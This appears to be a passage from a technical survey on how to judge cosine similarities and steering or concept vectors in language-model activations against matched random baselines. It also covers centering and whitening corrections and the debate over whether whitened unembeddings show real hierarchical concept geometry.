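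Selection also favours the concept vectors. The team chose the layer and strength that gave concept vectors the highest accuracy, then screened the vocabulary, kept the 300 words whose vectors worked best, and tested those on new tokens. They didn't select random directions at all. A fairer comparison would screen as many random directions in the same way and choose the best layer and strength for them too. Doing so would be unlikely to close the gap in Gemma, where almost none of the 600 random directions can have worked even once at the chosen setting.

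The larger gap in the evidence is that the Gaussian control vectors don't match the anisotropy of the activations. Before scaling, each concept vector is an activation minus the average, so it points along directions in which these activations vary, while a Gaussian vector mostly doesn't. The models may be detecting concepts, or just any large push along the directions in which word activations differ. Random vectors with the same covariance as the "Tell me about" activations would help to separate these explanations.

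Zou and colleagues provide a partial substitute by also examining words whose vectors the models located poorly. These vectors are centered activations too, so pointing in a direction where activations vary is not enough for a vector to be detected. However, the vectors for words the models located well might lie along directions with more variance. Comparing $v^\top\Sigma v/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ between the two groups would test this without rerunning the models.

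### Correcting wrong answers

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an equally sharp contrast between real and random directions in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They collected 72 cases in which Qwen3-32B answered a multiple-choice question correctly but got a reworded version wrong. Moving the reworded question's activation halfway toward the original's, at the last token in layer 54, corrected 51.4% of the failures. Adding isotropic random vectors of the same length as this shift corrected 2.78%, and adding random vectors perpendicular to the shift corrected 1.56%, with eight draws of each kind per case.

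The two controls are nearly the same test, because isotropic vectors are almost perpendicular to the correction. Both show that adding a vector of this length is not enough by itself to restore the answer. Neither tests whether the correction has to come from the same question. A correction from another question might work as well if both corrections mostly increased the model's confidence or favoured a particular answer letter.

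Hu and colleagues tested this in a later experiment on the output of one attention layer, with new questions and the answer options in four different orders. As controls, they used donor corrections, which are differences between original and reworded versions of other questions, adjusted to the same length as the real correction. There were 37 failures from 23 questions, with four draws of each control per failure:

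| Vector added | Failures rescued |
|---|---|
| The question's own correction | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| Donor with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| Donor with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 (3%) |
| Random | 0 of 148 |

Data-based controls do better than random ones, as we would expect if random vectors miss the directions that matter. But they still do much worse than the real correction, so the conclusion that corrections are specific to their question doesn't depend on the isotropic null. The sample is small, and many of the failures share a question. The vectors are also specific to their context in another sense, since 28 of the 32 reworded questions that failed in at least one order of the options failed in only one.

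A correction from the same question has an advantage besides its content. For a given step length, it brings the activation closest to the original. In Gemma 4 31B, Hu and colleagues controlled for this with mirrored donors. If $e$ is the direction of the question's own correction and $u$ a donor direction, both of length one, the mirrored donor is

$$u' = 2(e\cdot u)\,e - u.$$

The mirrored vector $u'$ has the same component along $e$ as the donor $u$, but the opposite component perpendicular to $e$. A step along $u'$ therefore ends as far from the original activation as an equal step along $u$. For donors from other kinds of rewording, the mirrored versions did more than the real donors to bring later activations back towards the original in 38 of 48 cases, the opposite of what we would expect if real donors were special. Neither version rescued many answers.

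Matching controls on length did not equalize the damage they did in the Gemma experiments. Isotropic vectors often made correct answers wrong, while donors of the same length did much less damage, particularly those from the same kind of rewording. GPT-2-XL showed the same pattern, but in GPT-2 small isotropic steps had the weaker effect. A control that breaks the model is unlikely to rescue its answers, so a low rescue rate may reflect damage instead of missing information. Damage is unlikely to explain the Qwen result, because the random vectors there changed the correct answer's lead by only 0.013 logits on average. Donors have a different problem, which is that they overlap with the target, and this can raise their rescue rate. In Gemma, corrections from different questions had an average cosine of 0.47 within one kind of rewording and 0.34 between kinds, compared with an isotropic chance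 level of 0.014.

### Random additions to a steering vector

Researchers also add random vectors to a steering vector to test whether its exact direction matters. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that some changes to the direction have no effect. If the output doesn't respond to a direction $v_0$, at least for small steps, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer the model identically, and we can't tell from its behaviour which one represents the concept.

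For five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one study added random unit vectors perpendicular to the steering vector and scored the text with automatic classifiers. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the study's 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. Two independent samples of 100 scores from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so these differences are close to what noise alone would produce. In a larger test with 50 random vectors, three of the ten trait-model pairs averaged above the threshold.

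This test is easy to pass because the perpendicular vectors were isotropic. If the steering vector was much longer than the unit-length vector added to it, the addition hardly changed its direction. If both had length one, their sum still has a cosine of 0.71 with the original, and in the SteerCheck data, vectors with about that cosine kept 91% of the effect. The argument that steering vectors aren't unique still holds, because it requires only one direction that doesn't affect the output. To support the stronger claim that most perpendicular directions are harmless, the experiment would have to add covariance-matched vectors as long as the steering vector.

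Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each contrastive vector with a principal component of the same activations. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the two had a cosine of −0.54, but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Two vectors that both had very little effect would also differ this little. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a simple check would be to reverse it. If the reversed component had the same effect, the classifier score would not depend on which way the activations were pushed, and the two vectors' similar effects would not be evidence about sentiment.

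## Mean-centering and whitening: how they work and what they change

A data-matched null changes the random directions to fit the activations. Researchers can instead transform the activations until they are close to isotropic, so that the isotropic random baseline becomes appropriate. The four common methods each use a reference sample of activations, with mean $\bar{x}$ and covariance $S$, and apply the same transformation to every activation in the analysis.

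### Four corrections

Mean-centering replaces each activation $x$ with $x - \bar{x}$. It removes the shared offset, which is what gives unrelated activations a high average cosine.

Per-coordinate standardization also divides every coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$z_j = \frac{x_j-\bar{x}_j}{\sqrt{S_{jj}}}.$$

All coordinates then have variance 1, so a rogue dimension has no more influence on the cosine than any other coordinate.

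Mu and Viswanath proposed a correction for word vectors that removes the largest principal components, which they called all-but-the-top:

1. Subtract $\bar{x}$ from every vector.
2. Find the eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_D$ of $S$ with the $D$ largest eigenvalues.
3. Remove the part of each centered vector that lies along them:

$$x' = (x-\bar{x}) - \sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(u_i\cdot(x-\bar{x})\big)\,u_i.$$

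They recommend setting $D$ to about $d/100$, which is 3 for their 300-dimensional vectors and would be 41 for a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. They acknowledge that discarding the strongest directions is counterintuitive, because ordinary dimensionality reduction discards the weakest. They do it because, they argue, the strongest directions influence all the word vectors in the same way.

Whitening keeps every direction but makes their variances equal:

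1. Subtract $\bar{x}$ from every activation.
2. Factor the covariance as $S = U\Lambda U^\top$, with the eigenvectors in the columns of $U$ and the eigenvalues in $\Lambda$.
3. Compute $S^{-1/2} = U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top$.
4. Replace each activation with $\tilde{x} = S^{-1/2}(x-\bar{x})$.

This divides the component along each eigenvector by its standard deviation, so the new covariance is $S^{-1/2}SS^{-1/2} = I$. Some versions leave out the final multiplication by $U$ or use a Cholesky factor instead. The results differ only by a rotation, so the cosines are the same.

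If an eigenvalue is close to zero, whitening multiplies whatever lies along that direction by a huge factor. The regularized form limits this by adding a constant $\varepsilon$ to every eigenvalue:

$$\tilde{x} = (S+\varepsilon I)^{-1/2}(x-\bar{x}).$$

Directions with variance far above $\varepsilon$ end up with variance close to 1. Those with variance far below $\varepsilon$ are all multiplied by about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so their variance ends up far below 1. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives full whitening, and a very large $\varepsilon$ gives mean-centering with a uniform rescaling.

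### What each correction leaves behind

Centering moves the cloud of activations to the origin without changing its shape. The typical chance cosine is still $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$, so centering alone does not restore the isotropic null. For example, after Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted the mean, one to three coordinates still determined which tokens looked similar in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

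The earlier cloud in 1,000 dimensions, with variance 100 in one direction and 1 in the others, shows how the four corrections differ. Its long direction may be a coordinate axis or a random mixture of all the coordinates:

| Correction | PR, long direction is a coordinate | PR, long direction is a mixture | Typical chance cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centering | 110 | 110 | 0.095 in both cases |
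| Standardization | 1,000 | about 140 | 0.032 or 0.085 |
| Removing the top component | 999 | 999 | 0.032 in both cases |
| Whitening | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.032 in both cases |

Standardization works if the large variances belong to single coordinates, but it doesn't remove correlations between coordinates. Let $\overline{r^2}$ be the average squared correlation between two different coordinates. After standardization, the covariance matrix has ones on its diagonal and the correlations elsewhere, so

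$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{d}{1+(d-1)\,\overline{r^2}}.$$

Even weak correlations between coordinates can make the participation ratio small after standardization. If the coordinates of a 4,096-dimensional stream have typical correlations of 0.1, the ratio is only 98, and the chance level is 0.10 instead of 0.016.

Standardizing each coordinate does not remove correlations between coordinates, which is easy to miss in synthetic data where the coordinates are independent. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) derives the $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule for centered vectors with independent coordinates and describes standardization as removing first- and second-order effects. That is correct under independence, but real activations have correlated coordinates.

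Removing the top component works perfectly in the table because the cloud has only one large direction. It works less well when the eigenvalues fall off gradually. If the $i$-th eigenvalue of a 4,096-dimensional cloud is proportional to $1/i$, the participation ratio is 48. Removing the top 41 components raises the ratio to about 880 and lowers the chance level from 0.14 to 0.034, which is still about twice the isotropic value.

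### An example with two vectors

Take a two-dimensional cloud with mean zero and $S = \operatorname{diag}(100, 1)$, and the vectors $u = (10, 1)$ and $v = (10, -1)$. Each is one standard deviation from the mean in both coordinates. Their cosine is

$$\frac{100-1}{100+1} = 0.98.$$

Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The vectors become $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and their cosine is 0. Standardization gives the same result here because the coordinates are uncorrelated. Removing the top principal component leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, with a cosine of −1.

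So the same two vectors are almost parallel, perpendicular or opposite, depending on the correction. The original 0.98 is right if a step of a given length matters equally in both coordinates. Whitening is appropriate if we want to measure steps in standard deviations, and removing the first coordinate is appropriate if it is a nuisance. We can't determine from the covariance which of these conditions holds.

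### Displacements and probe weights transform differently

A contrastive direction or a steering vector is a difference between two points in activation space. Whitening multiplies both points by $S^{-1/2}$, so it also multiplies their difference by $S^{-1/2}$.

The weights $w$ of a linear probe are not a displacement. They turn an activation into a score, $w \cdot x$, and this score shouldn't change just because we have changed the coordinates. Since

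$$w\cdot x = (S^{1/2}w)\cdot(S^{-1/2}x),$$

the weights have to be multiplied by $S^{1/2}$. The same goes for gradients and for the rows of the unembedding matrix, which also act on activations through dot products. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder's weights transform like a probe and the decoder's directions transform like displacements.

Using the wrong transformation can change a result a lot. In the two-dimensional example, consider a probe with weights $w = (0.1, 1)$. Its score for $u = (10, 1)$ is 2. After whitening, $u$ and the correct weights are both $(1, 1)$, so the score is still 2 and their cosine is 1. If we multiplied the weights by $S^{-1/2}$ instead, we would get $(0.01, 1)$, a score of 1.01 and a cosine of 0.71.

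After the correct transformation, the cosine between two probes has a simple interpretation:

$$\frac{w_1^\top S\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top S\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top S\, w_2}}.$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores across the reference activations. Two probes with perpendicular raw weights can still give highly correlated scores if both respond to a direction with a lot of variance.

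A steering vector found in whitened coordinates also has to be multiplied by $S^{1/2}$ to convert it back to the original coordinates before it is added to a model's activations.

### Effects on sentence similarity

Researchers usually test these corrections by checking whether cosines agree better with human judgment afterwards. People rate how similar pairs of words or sentences are, and the researchers compute the rank correlation between the ratings and the cosines.

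Mu and Viswanath tested all-but-the-top on two sets of word vectors and seven word-similarity datasets. The correlation rose in 13 of the 14 combinations, and the average gain across all 14 was 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Gains on word analogies were smaller, at 0.4 points. Mu and Viswanath suggest this is because solving an analogy involves subtracting word vectors, which already cancels part of what they share.

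In 2021, Su, Cao and colleagues, in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, applied whitening to sentence embeddings. A week later, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, published a similar study of four models and seven datasets:

| Model | Average before | Average after | SICK before | SICK after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63.0 | 67.8 | 63.8 | 60.3 |
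| RoBERTa-base | 59.5 | 67.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| DistilBERT | 64.1 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 58.3 |
| LaBSE | 71.6 | 71.7 | 68.4 | 63.3 |

Average scores rose for all four models, but their scores on the SICK dataset fell. LaBSE, which its developers had already trained to match translated sentences, gained almost nothing overall.

Later work made whitening part of other procedures. *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) applies it during training rather than afterwards. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitens embeddings and reduces their dimension to help choose training examples. Whitening with reduced dimension normally keeps the leading components, while all-but-the-top discards them, but both can improve cosine similarities by stopping a few components from dominating.

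Timkey and van Schijndel compared corrections for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, using 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. Standardization was the most reliable, improving every layer except the early ones of BERT. Removing seven components with all-but-the-top did little for the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one worked better in RoBERTa, but no number helped significantly in GPT-2's last layer. After standardization, the later layers agreed with human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so their apparent decline in quality had come mostly from a few coordinates.

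### Removing dominant directions in 19 encoders

Parupudi tested whether dominant directions make cosine similarity perform badly. The study covers 19 encoders, 19 similarity metrics and seven datasets on similarity, paraphrase and inference. In nine of the encoders, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. Parupudi calls these nine crowded and the other ten well spread.

No alternative metric usefully improved on cosine for the well-spread encoders, but for the crowded ones the best alternative raised the rank correlation by 0.055 on average. The successful alternatives compare the ranks of the coordinates or add up absolute differences, so one huge coordinate has less influence on them. Whether an encoder benefited was linked to its geometry rather than its training. E5-Mistral, for example, was trained with a cosine objective, but it is crowded and benefits from other metrics.

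Parupudi then removed the top principal components and scored cosine again:

| Components removed | Mean rank correlation of cosine, crowded encoders | Reduction in the alternatives' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.324 | – |
| 1 | 0.364 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.417 | 87% |

All nine crowded encoders improved. After correction, cosine scored 0.417, while the best alternative metric scored about 0.379 on the original embeddings, so correcting the space helped more than changing the metric. The corrected score was still well below the 0.602 that cosine averages on the well-spread encoders. Most of that gap must have other causes, such as most crowded encoders being plain language models not trained to compare sentences.

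As a control, Parupudi removed ten random perpendicular directions. This barely changed the alternatives' advantage, which went from 0.055 to 0.049, so losing ten dimensions doesn't by itself explain the improvement. But ten isotropic random directions contain only about 1.3% of the total variance in a 768-dimensional encoder. Removing components 11 to 20 would be a stricter control because it would show whether the largest few are special. The control also gave a strange result for GPT-2, where the advantage rose from 0.148 to 0.21.

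On the well-spread encoders, removing ten components lowered the correlation by 0.014 on average. The loss is small, but it suggests that the leading components of those encoders contain useful information.

### Mean-centered steering vectors

Centering makes no difference to an ordinary contrastive direction, because the shared offset already cancels out of it.

Mean-centering matters when there are examples of a target but no natural opposite, as with a literary genre. Without it, the average activation for the target is mostly the shared offset. If the offset is ten times as long as the part specific to the genre, and perpendicular to it, the average has a cosine of 0.995 with the offset. Steering with that average would mostly push the model along a direction common to all text.

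The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract the mean activation of a general training dataset from that of the target dataset. It reports that the resulting vectors reduced toxicity more than existing steering methods and made stories use more words typical of the target genre. These comparisons support centering, but they don't replace a comparison with random vectors.

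*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) builds steering vectors for languages by subtracting the mean of all the other languages from the target's mean. If each language has equal weight, this is mean-centering in another form. For $k$ languages with means $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ and overall mean $\bar{\mu}$,

$$\mu_L - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq L}\mu_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(\mu_L-\bar{\mu}).$$

After mean-centering, the $k$ language vectors sum to zero, so their pairwise cosines can't all be zero. If the vectors have equal length, the average cosine is $-1/(k-1)$, or −0.11 for ten languages. A slightly negative cosine between two languages' vectors therefore isn't evidence that the model treats those languages as opposites.

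Centering can also be combined with a penalty on unwanted directions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) centers all activations on the average of the class means, $\bar{\mu}$, and then computes for each class $c$ a matrix that we can write as

$$S_c = \Sigma_c + (\mu_c-\bar{\mu})(\mu_c-\bar{\mu})^\top.$$

The method uses these matrices to penalize a candidate direction if a nuisance class varies or is displaced along it. Whitening with $\Sigma_c$ alone would ignore the displacement.

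### Are dominant directions noise or information?

All-but-the-top treats the directions with the most variance as noise, and some of the earlier measurements support this. In word vectors these directions mostly track word frequency, and the rogue dimensions in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly affect the models' predictions.

BERT, however, depends on its outlier dimensions, and Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) found in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* that a single outlier dimension of a fine-tuned model can be enough to perform a classification task with few errors. Fine-tuning may have put the task information there, since it trains the model to make the classes easy to separate. But removing the dimension from such a model would still remove that information.

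Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, trained simple classifiers on embeddings from eight models, using seven datasets, before and after five variants of whitening. Average accuracy fell for every model, from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT and from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA. In their similarity tests, whitening helped BERT and LLaMA but generally not the models fine-tuned for embeddings. LLaMA 2's IsoScore rose from near 0 to near 1 while its average accuracy dropped by 15 points, so making embeddings more isotropic does not necessarily make them more useful.

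If $S$ is invertible, whitening preserves the information that a linear classifier needs, because any linear boundary with weights $w$ in the original space has an exact equivalent in the whitened space, with weights $S^{1/2}w$. The loss in performance must come from how well the classifier can learn that boundary from a limited sample.

One reason is that whitening shrinks the directions that separate the classes if they have high variance. In the earlier example of two round clusters in 1,000 dimensions with centres 20 apart, two activations from the same cluster have an average cosine of 0.09 after centering, and two from different clusters have −0.09. Whitening reduces these to 0.001 and −0.001, while the spread due to chance stays at about 0.03. A probe along the line between the centres would still separate the clusters perfectly, but the cosines no longer show that there are two clusters.

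The second reason is estimation noise. Under the elliptical model, a new activation that was not in the reference sample has an average squared length after whitening of about

$$\frac{d}{1-d/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of reference activations. The correct value is $d$. The excess is 11% with ten samples per dimension and 100% with two, and it comes from directions whose variance the sample underestimates. Forooghi and colleagues' results fit this explanation:

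| Dataset | Samples | Accuracy lost, BERT ($d = 768$) | Accuracy lost, LLaMA ($d = 4{,}096$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 3,777 | 4.0 | 29.6 |
| TREC | 5,956 | 3.0 | 29.5 |
| SST-F | 8,544 | 4.3 | 11.6 |
| SUBJ | 10,002 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| MPQA | 10,608 | 2.2 | 10.5 |
| MR | 10,664 | 2.2 | 11.2 |

LLaMA lost by far the most on the two datasets with the fewest samples per dimension. CR has fewer samples than LLaMA has dimensions, so if the covariance was estimated from each dataset separately, it was not invertible for CR. Whitening so few vectors also makes them nearly perpendicular to one another, whatever they represent. The seventh dataset, MRPC, doesn't fit the pattern. It has only 1,513 samples, but LLaMA lost just 5.1 points on it, perhaps because accuracy started at only 72% and had less room to fall.

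Estimating the covariance from a million other sentences would distinguish between the two explanations. If accuracy recovered, noise was the main problem. If it didn't, the dominant directions probably helped the classifiers. Regularization addresses only the noise, because it limits how much whitening amplifies directions with small eigenvalues but still whitens those with large eigenvalues almost fully.

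Two unrelated activations share the dominant directions whether or not those directions are noise, so judging an uncorrected cosine against chance requires a data-matched null. Whether the directions are noise does matter when someone removes or shrinks them and then concludes that a concept is absent.

### Choosing the reference data

The mean and covariance depend on the reference sample, and a poor choice can undo the correction. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, showed this for word vectors. A standard mean counts every word in the vocabulary once, although "the" is more than a million times as common as "isotropy". They weighted each word by its frequency instead, and tested both versions with GloVe vectors on a sentence-similarity benchmark:

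| Correction | Every word counts equally | Words weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Centering | 45.2 | 52.3 |
| Whitening | 52.2 | 66.9 |

Centering on the unweighted mean made the vectors slightly worse. Scores improved further when Yokoi and colleagues used word frequencies from the evaluation dataset.

Activations recorded from running text are already weighted correctly, because common tokens appear more often in the sample. In anything with one vector per vocabulary entry, such as the rows of the unembedding matrix, common and rare tokens count equally, so the weighting is wrong again.

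The reference sample should therefore resemble the activations that the null is about. If the reference covariance is $S$ but the activations under study have covariance $T$, whitening gives them the covariance $S^{-1/2}TS^{-1/2}$, which is the identity only if $T = S$. Suppose the activations are isotropic in 1,000 dimensions, but the reference sample has only a hundredth of their variance in one direction. This could happen if the direction separates languages and the reference text is almost all English. Whitening then stretches the activations by a factor of 10 along that direction, which makes them anisotropic and lowers their participation ratio from 1,000 to 110.

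Mean-centering leaves an offset behind if the mean comes from the wrong set of data. For example, if we subtracted the average over all prompts from the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, answers to the same prompt would still share most of their offset. A comparison of answers to one prompt should therefore use that prompt's own mean.

But a very narrow reference removes more than the offset. Mu and Viswanath make this point about an earlier method that took its top direction from the sentences of each test dataset. For a dataset of headlines, that direction may encode what news articles have in common. Removing it is fine for comparing headlines with each other, but not for finding out whether the model represents news.

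First tokens can distort these corrections as well as the random baselines. In the earlier example, where one token in 128 has a massive activation, standardization or whitening would divide the affected coordinate by 88 for every token, shrinking it almost to zero for the other 127.

Estimating the mean takes far fewer samples than estimating the covariance. Subtracting an average over $n$ independent activations adds the same estimation error to every centered vector, which gives unrelated activations an expected cosine of about $1/(n+1)$. With 1,000 activations this is 0.001, well below the isotropic chance level of 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Whitening requires at least ten samples per dimension, or about 41,000 for 4,096 dimensions, and preferably many more.

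We can check a reference sample by applying the correction estimated from it to new activations from the population under study. If the whitening worked, their average cosine should be close to zero and their participation ratio close to $d$, after allowing for sample size. If the participation ratio is much lower, the $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule is still wrong for these activations.

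## Concept geometry re-examined with matched baselines

Whitening can make the isotropic baseline appropriate, but it can also create geometry that could be mistaken for a discovery. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) whitened the unembedding matrix in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They reported that hierarchically related concepts lie at right angles and that categories form simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents). Critics then found the same shapes in nonsense categories and in untrained weights.

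### An inner product from the unembedding matrix

The unembedding matrix has one row $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$. If $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation for a text $x$, the probability of $y$ coming next is

$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}.$$

A model's predictions don't determine the angles between its unembedding rows. If we multiply every row by an invertible matrix $A$ and every activation by $A^{-\top}$, the dot products between rows and activations stay the same, and so do the predictions, but the cosine between the rows for "king" and "queen" can change to almost anything. We therefore have to choose an inner product before we can say that two concepts are perpendicular.

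Park and colleagues base the choice on causal separability. Two concepts are causally separable if we can vary them freely, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. A causal inner product makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues estimate this inner product by whitening the rows, counting every vocabulary token equally. We write $g(y)$ for the whitened row of token $y$. Dot products between whitened rows are dot products weighted by the inverse covariance.

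Their theory also covers features with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. A vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ for this feature should make animal words more likely when we add it to an activation, without favouring dogs over eagles. Since the addition raises the score of token $y$ by $\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot g(y)$, all animal words must have the same dot product with the vector. Hence

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot\big(g(\text{dog})-g(\text{eagle})\big)=0,$$

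and a mammal-versus-bird direction made of such differences is perpendicular to $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. Their theorem extends this to parents and children in a hierarchy, so that $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ is perpendicular to $\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}$. They represent a category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} by the polytope with the four vectors as corners, and prove that natural categories give simplices.

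There is a good case for this approach. The whitened cosines are the same whichever $A$ we start from, so they don't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The right angles follow from a reasonable requirement about steering, which Park and colleagues stated before looking for right angles. For each of 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings, they also estimated a vector from some of the category's words and projected the rest onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members of most noun categories in Gemma-2B averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the vectors among tokens. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same. In a talk on the paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) also compared the cosines between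 category vectors with the path lengths between the same categories in WordNet, and argued that the cosines capture how the categories are related.

### The same shapes without the concepts

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the original code on inputs that should not have produced these shapes. They made five categories of unrelated words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories formed simplices, and their plots showed the same right angles as the plots for animals. The animal categories also formed polytopes when the unembedding matrix was random and untrained.

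Golechha and colleagues also tested opposites. Joy words, plotted against an axis for sadness, scattered around zero, although we might expect them to be on the negative side. They concluded that the results about right angles and polytopes are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

The two-dimensional plots are weak evidence for either side. A commenter on the critique noticed that the mammal words, which are also animal words, had helped determine the animal axis, so they were bound to score highly on both axes. The commenter also read the code as subtracting from the vertical axis whatever it shared with the horizontal one. If that reading is right, the axes would be perpendicular whichever two vectors were used.

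### Why whitening makes vectors perpendicular

Suppose first that the vocabulary has no more tokens than the model has dimensions. Let $W$ be the unembedding matrix, with $V$ linearly independent rows and $d\ge V$ columns. We whiten the rows by their own second moment, $M = W^\top W/V$, without centering them. If $V<d$, some eigenvalues of $M$ are zero, and we invert only the others. The whitened matrix is $G = WM^{-1/2}$, and its rows have dot products

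$$GG^\top = V\,W(W^\top W)^{+}W^\top = V\,I_V,$$

where $^{+}$ denotes this partial inverse. The last step works because $W(W^\top W)^+W^\top$ projects onto the space spanned by the columns of $W$, and that space has all $V$ dimensions. Every pair of distinct tokens is therefore exactly perpendicular, whatever the rows were before. Centering the rows first changes the result slightly. The cosine between any two tokens is then $-1/(V-1)$, which makes the vocabulary a regular simplex.

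Real vocabularies are much larger than $d$, so the rows can't all be perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues handle this case by assuming random vectors on a sphere. We don't need that assumption. Whitening ensures that $G^\top G = V\,I_d$, so the squared dot products over all pairs of rows, including each row with itself, add up to

$$\sum_{i,j}(g_i\cdot g_j)^2=\operatorname{tr}\big(G^\top G\,G^\top G\big)=V^2 d.$$

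The average squared length of a row is $d$. If all rows have this length, the mean squared cosine between different tokens is

$$\frac{V-d}{d\,(V-1)},$$

which is zero for $V=d$ and approaches $1/d$ as $V$ grows. (For rows of unequal length, nearly the same result holds if we weight each pair by the product of its squared lengths.) Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so the root-mean-square cosine is 0.022. It would be 0.022 for random weights too.

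Whitening sets only this average. Training still determines which of the roughly 33 billion pairs have large cosines, so clusters of related words can survive whitening. We learn nothing about the model from finding that most whitened vectors are nearly perpendicular, but we might learn something if particular vectors have cosines well above 0.022.

Simplices are even easier to obtain. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and it is nearly regular if their vectors have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular. Its size is more informative than its shape. The average of 100 perpendicular vectors of length one has a length of 0.1, but if the vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.1, the length is 0.33. The corners for a real category should therefore be farther from the origin than those for a nonsense category with the same number of words.

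### Right angles from shared words

According to the theorem about hierarchies, the parent vector is perpendicular to the child vector minus the parent vector. Near-perpendicular tokens alone don't explain this. If parent and child were unrelated vectors of equal length, their cosine would be near 0, but the cosine between the parent and the difference would be about −0.71.

Golechha and colleagues show where the right angle comes from with an invented hierarchy. Take six tokens, *a* to *f*, with perpendicular vectors of length one. Call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs", and call *a* a special kind of blegg. A vector that satisfies the theory for bleggs is

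$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}=\tfrac13(g_a+g_b+g_c),$$

and the vector for the special kind is $g_a$. Both $\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot g_a$ and $\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot\ell_{\text{blegg}}$ equal $1/3$, so $\ell_{\text{blegg}}$ is exactly perpendicular to $g_a-\ell_{\text{blegg}}$. The categories mean nothing. The right angle appears because the child's token is also one of the parent's tokens.

The same effect occurs on average for random vectors in a large vocabulary. If we estimate the parent from $n_P$ words and the child from $n_C$ of the same words, the expected dot product is zero. If we use separate words for the two, the overlap disappears, and the cosine is about

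$$-\sqrt{\frac{n_C}{n_C+n_P}},$$

or −0.5 for 50 child words and 150 parent words. Separate words therefore give a test that meaningless categories fail.

### The reply and the added baselines

Park and colleagues accepted that their first experiments lacked baselines and added several to a revised version of the paper. The comparisons below use the cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference. The last column gives our calculation for averages of words that have nothing in common.

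| Vectors | Their result | Prediction for unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| Real child, random parent | Not zero | −0.71 for equal lengths |
| Shuffled rows, overlapping words | Near zero | 0 |
| Shuffled rows, separate words | Not near zero | −0.5 for 50 and 150 words |
| Real rows, overlapping words | Near zero | 0 |
| Real rows, separate words | Near zero | −0.5 for 50 and 150 words |

The result for random parents shows that high dimension alone doesn't produce the right angle, but overlapping words could still be the cause. The comparison with separate words rules that out, because real categories kept their right angles and shuffled ones lost them.

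The critics also objected to the plot of joy and sadness, which had an axis for sadness but none for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22, ten times the typical value for unrelated words, so whitening had not erased the relationship. But the cosine is positive, so the two vectors seem to share more as emotions than they differ as opposites. Park and colleagues argue that the vectors don't have to point in opposite directions, because some contexts make both sad and joyful words more likely. This is consistent with their definition of causal separability, although it makes the geometry less useful for turning sadness into joy by reversing a vector.

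### What survives

Whitening and high dimension produce both the simplices and the general near-perpendicularity, so neither is evidence about trained models. The result for held-out words still holds. A direction fitted to 50 words in 2,048 dimensions can give all of them the same projection, whatever they mean, so the training words can't show that a category has shared structure. But a new word from a shuffled category has no systematic relation to the fitted direction, so its expected projection is about zero. Real held-out words had projections near 1, so words in the same WordNet category share a reproducible component.

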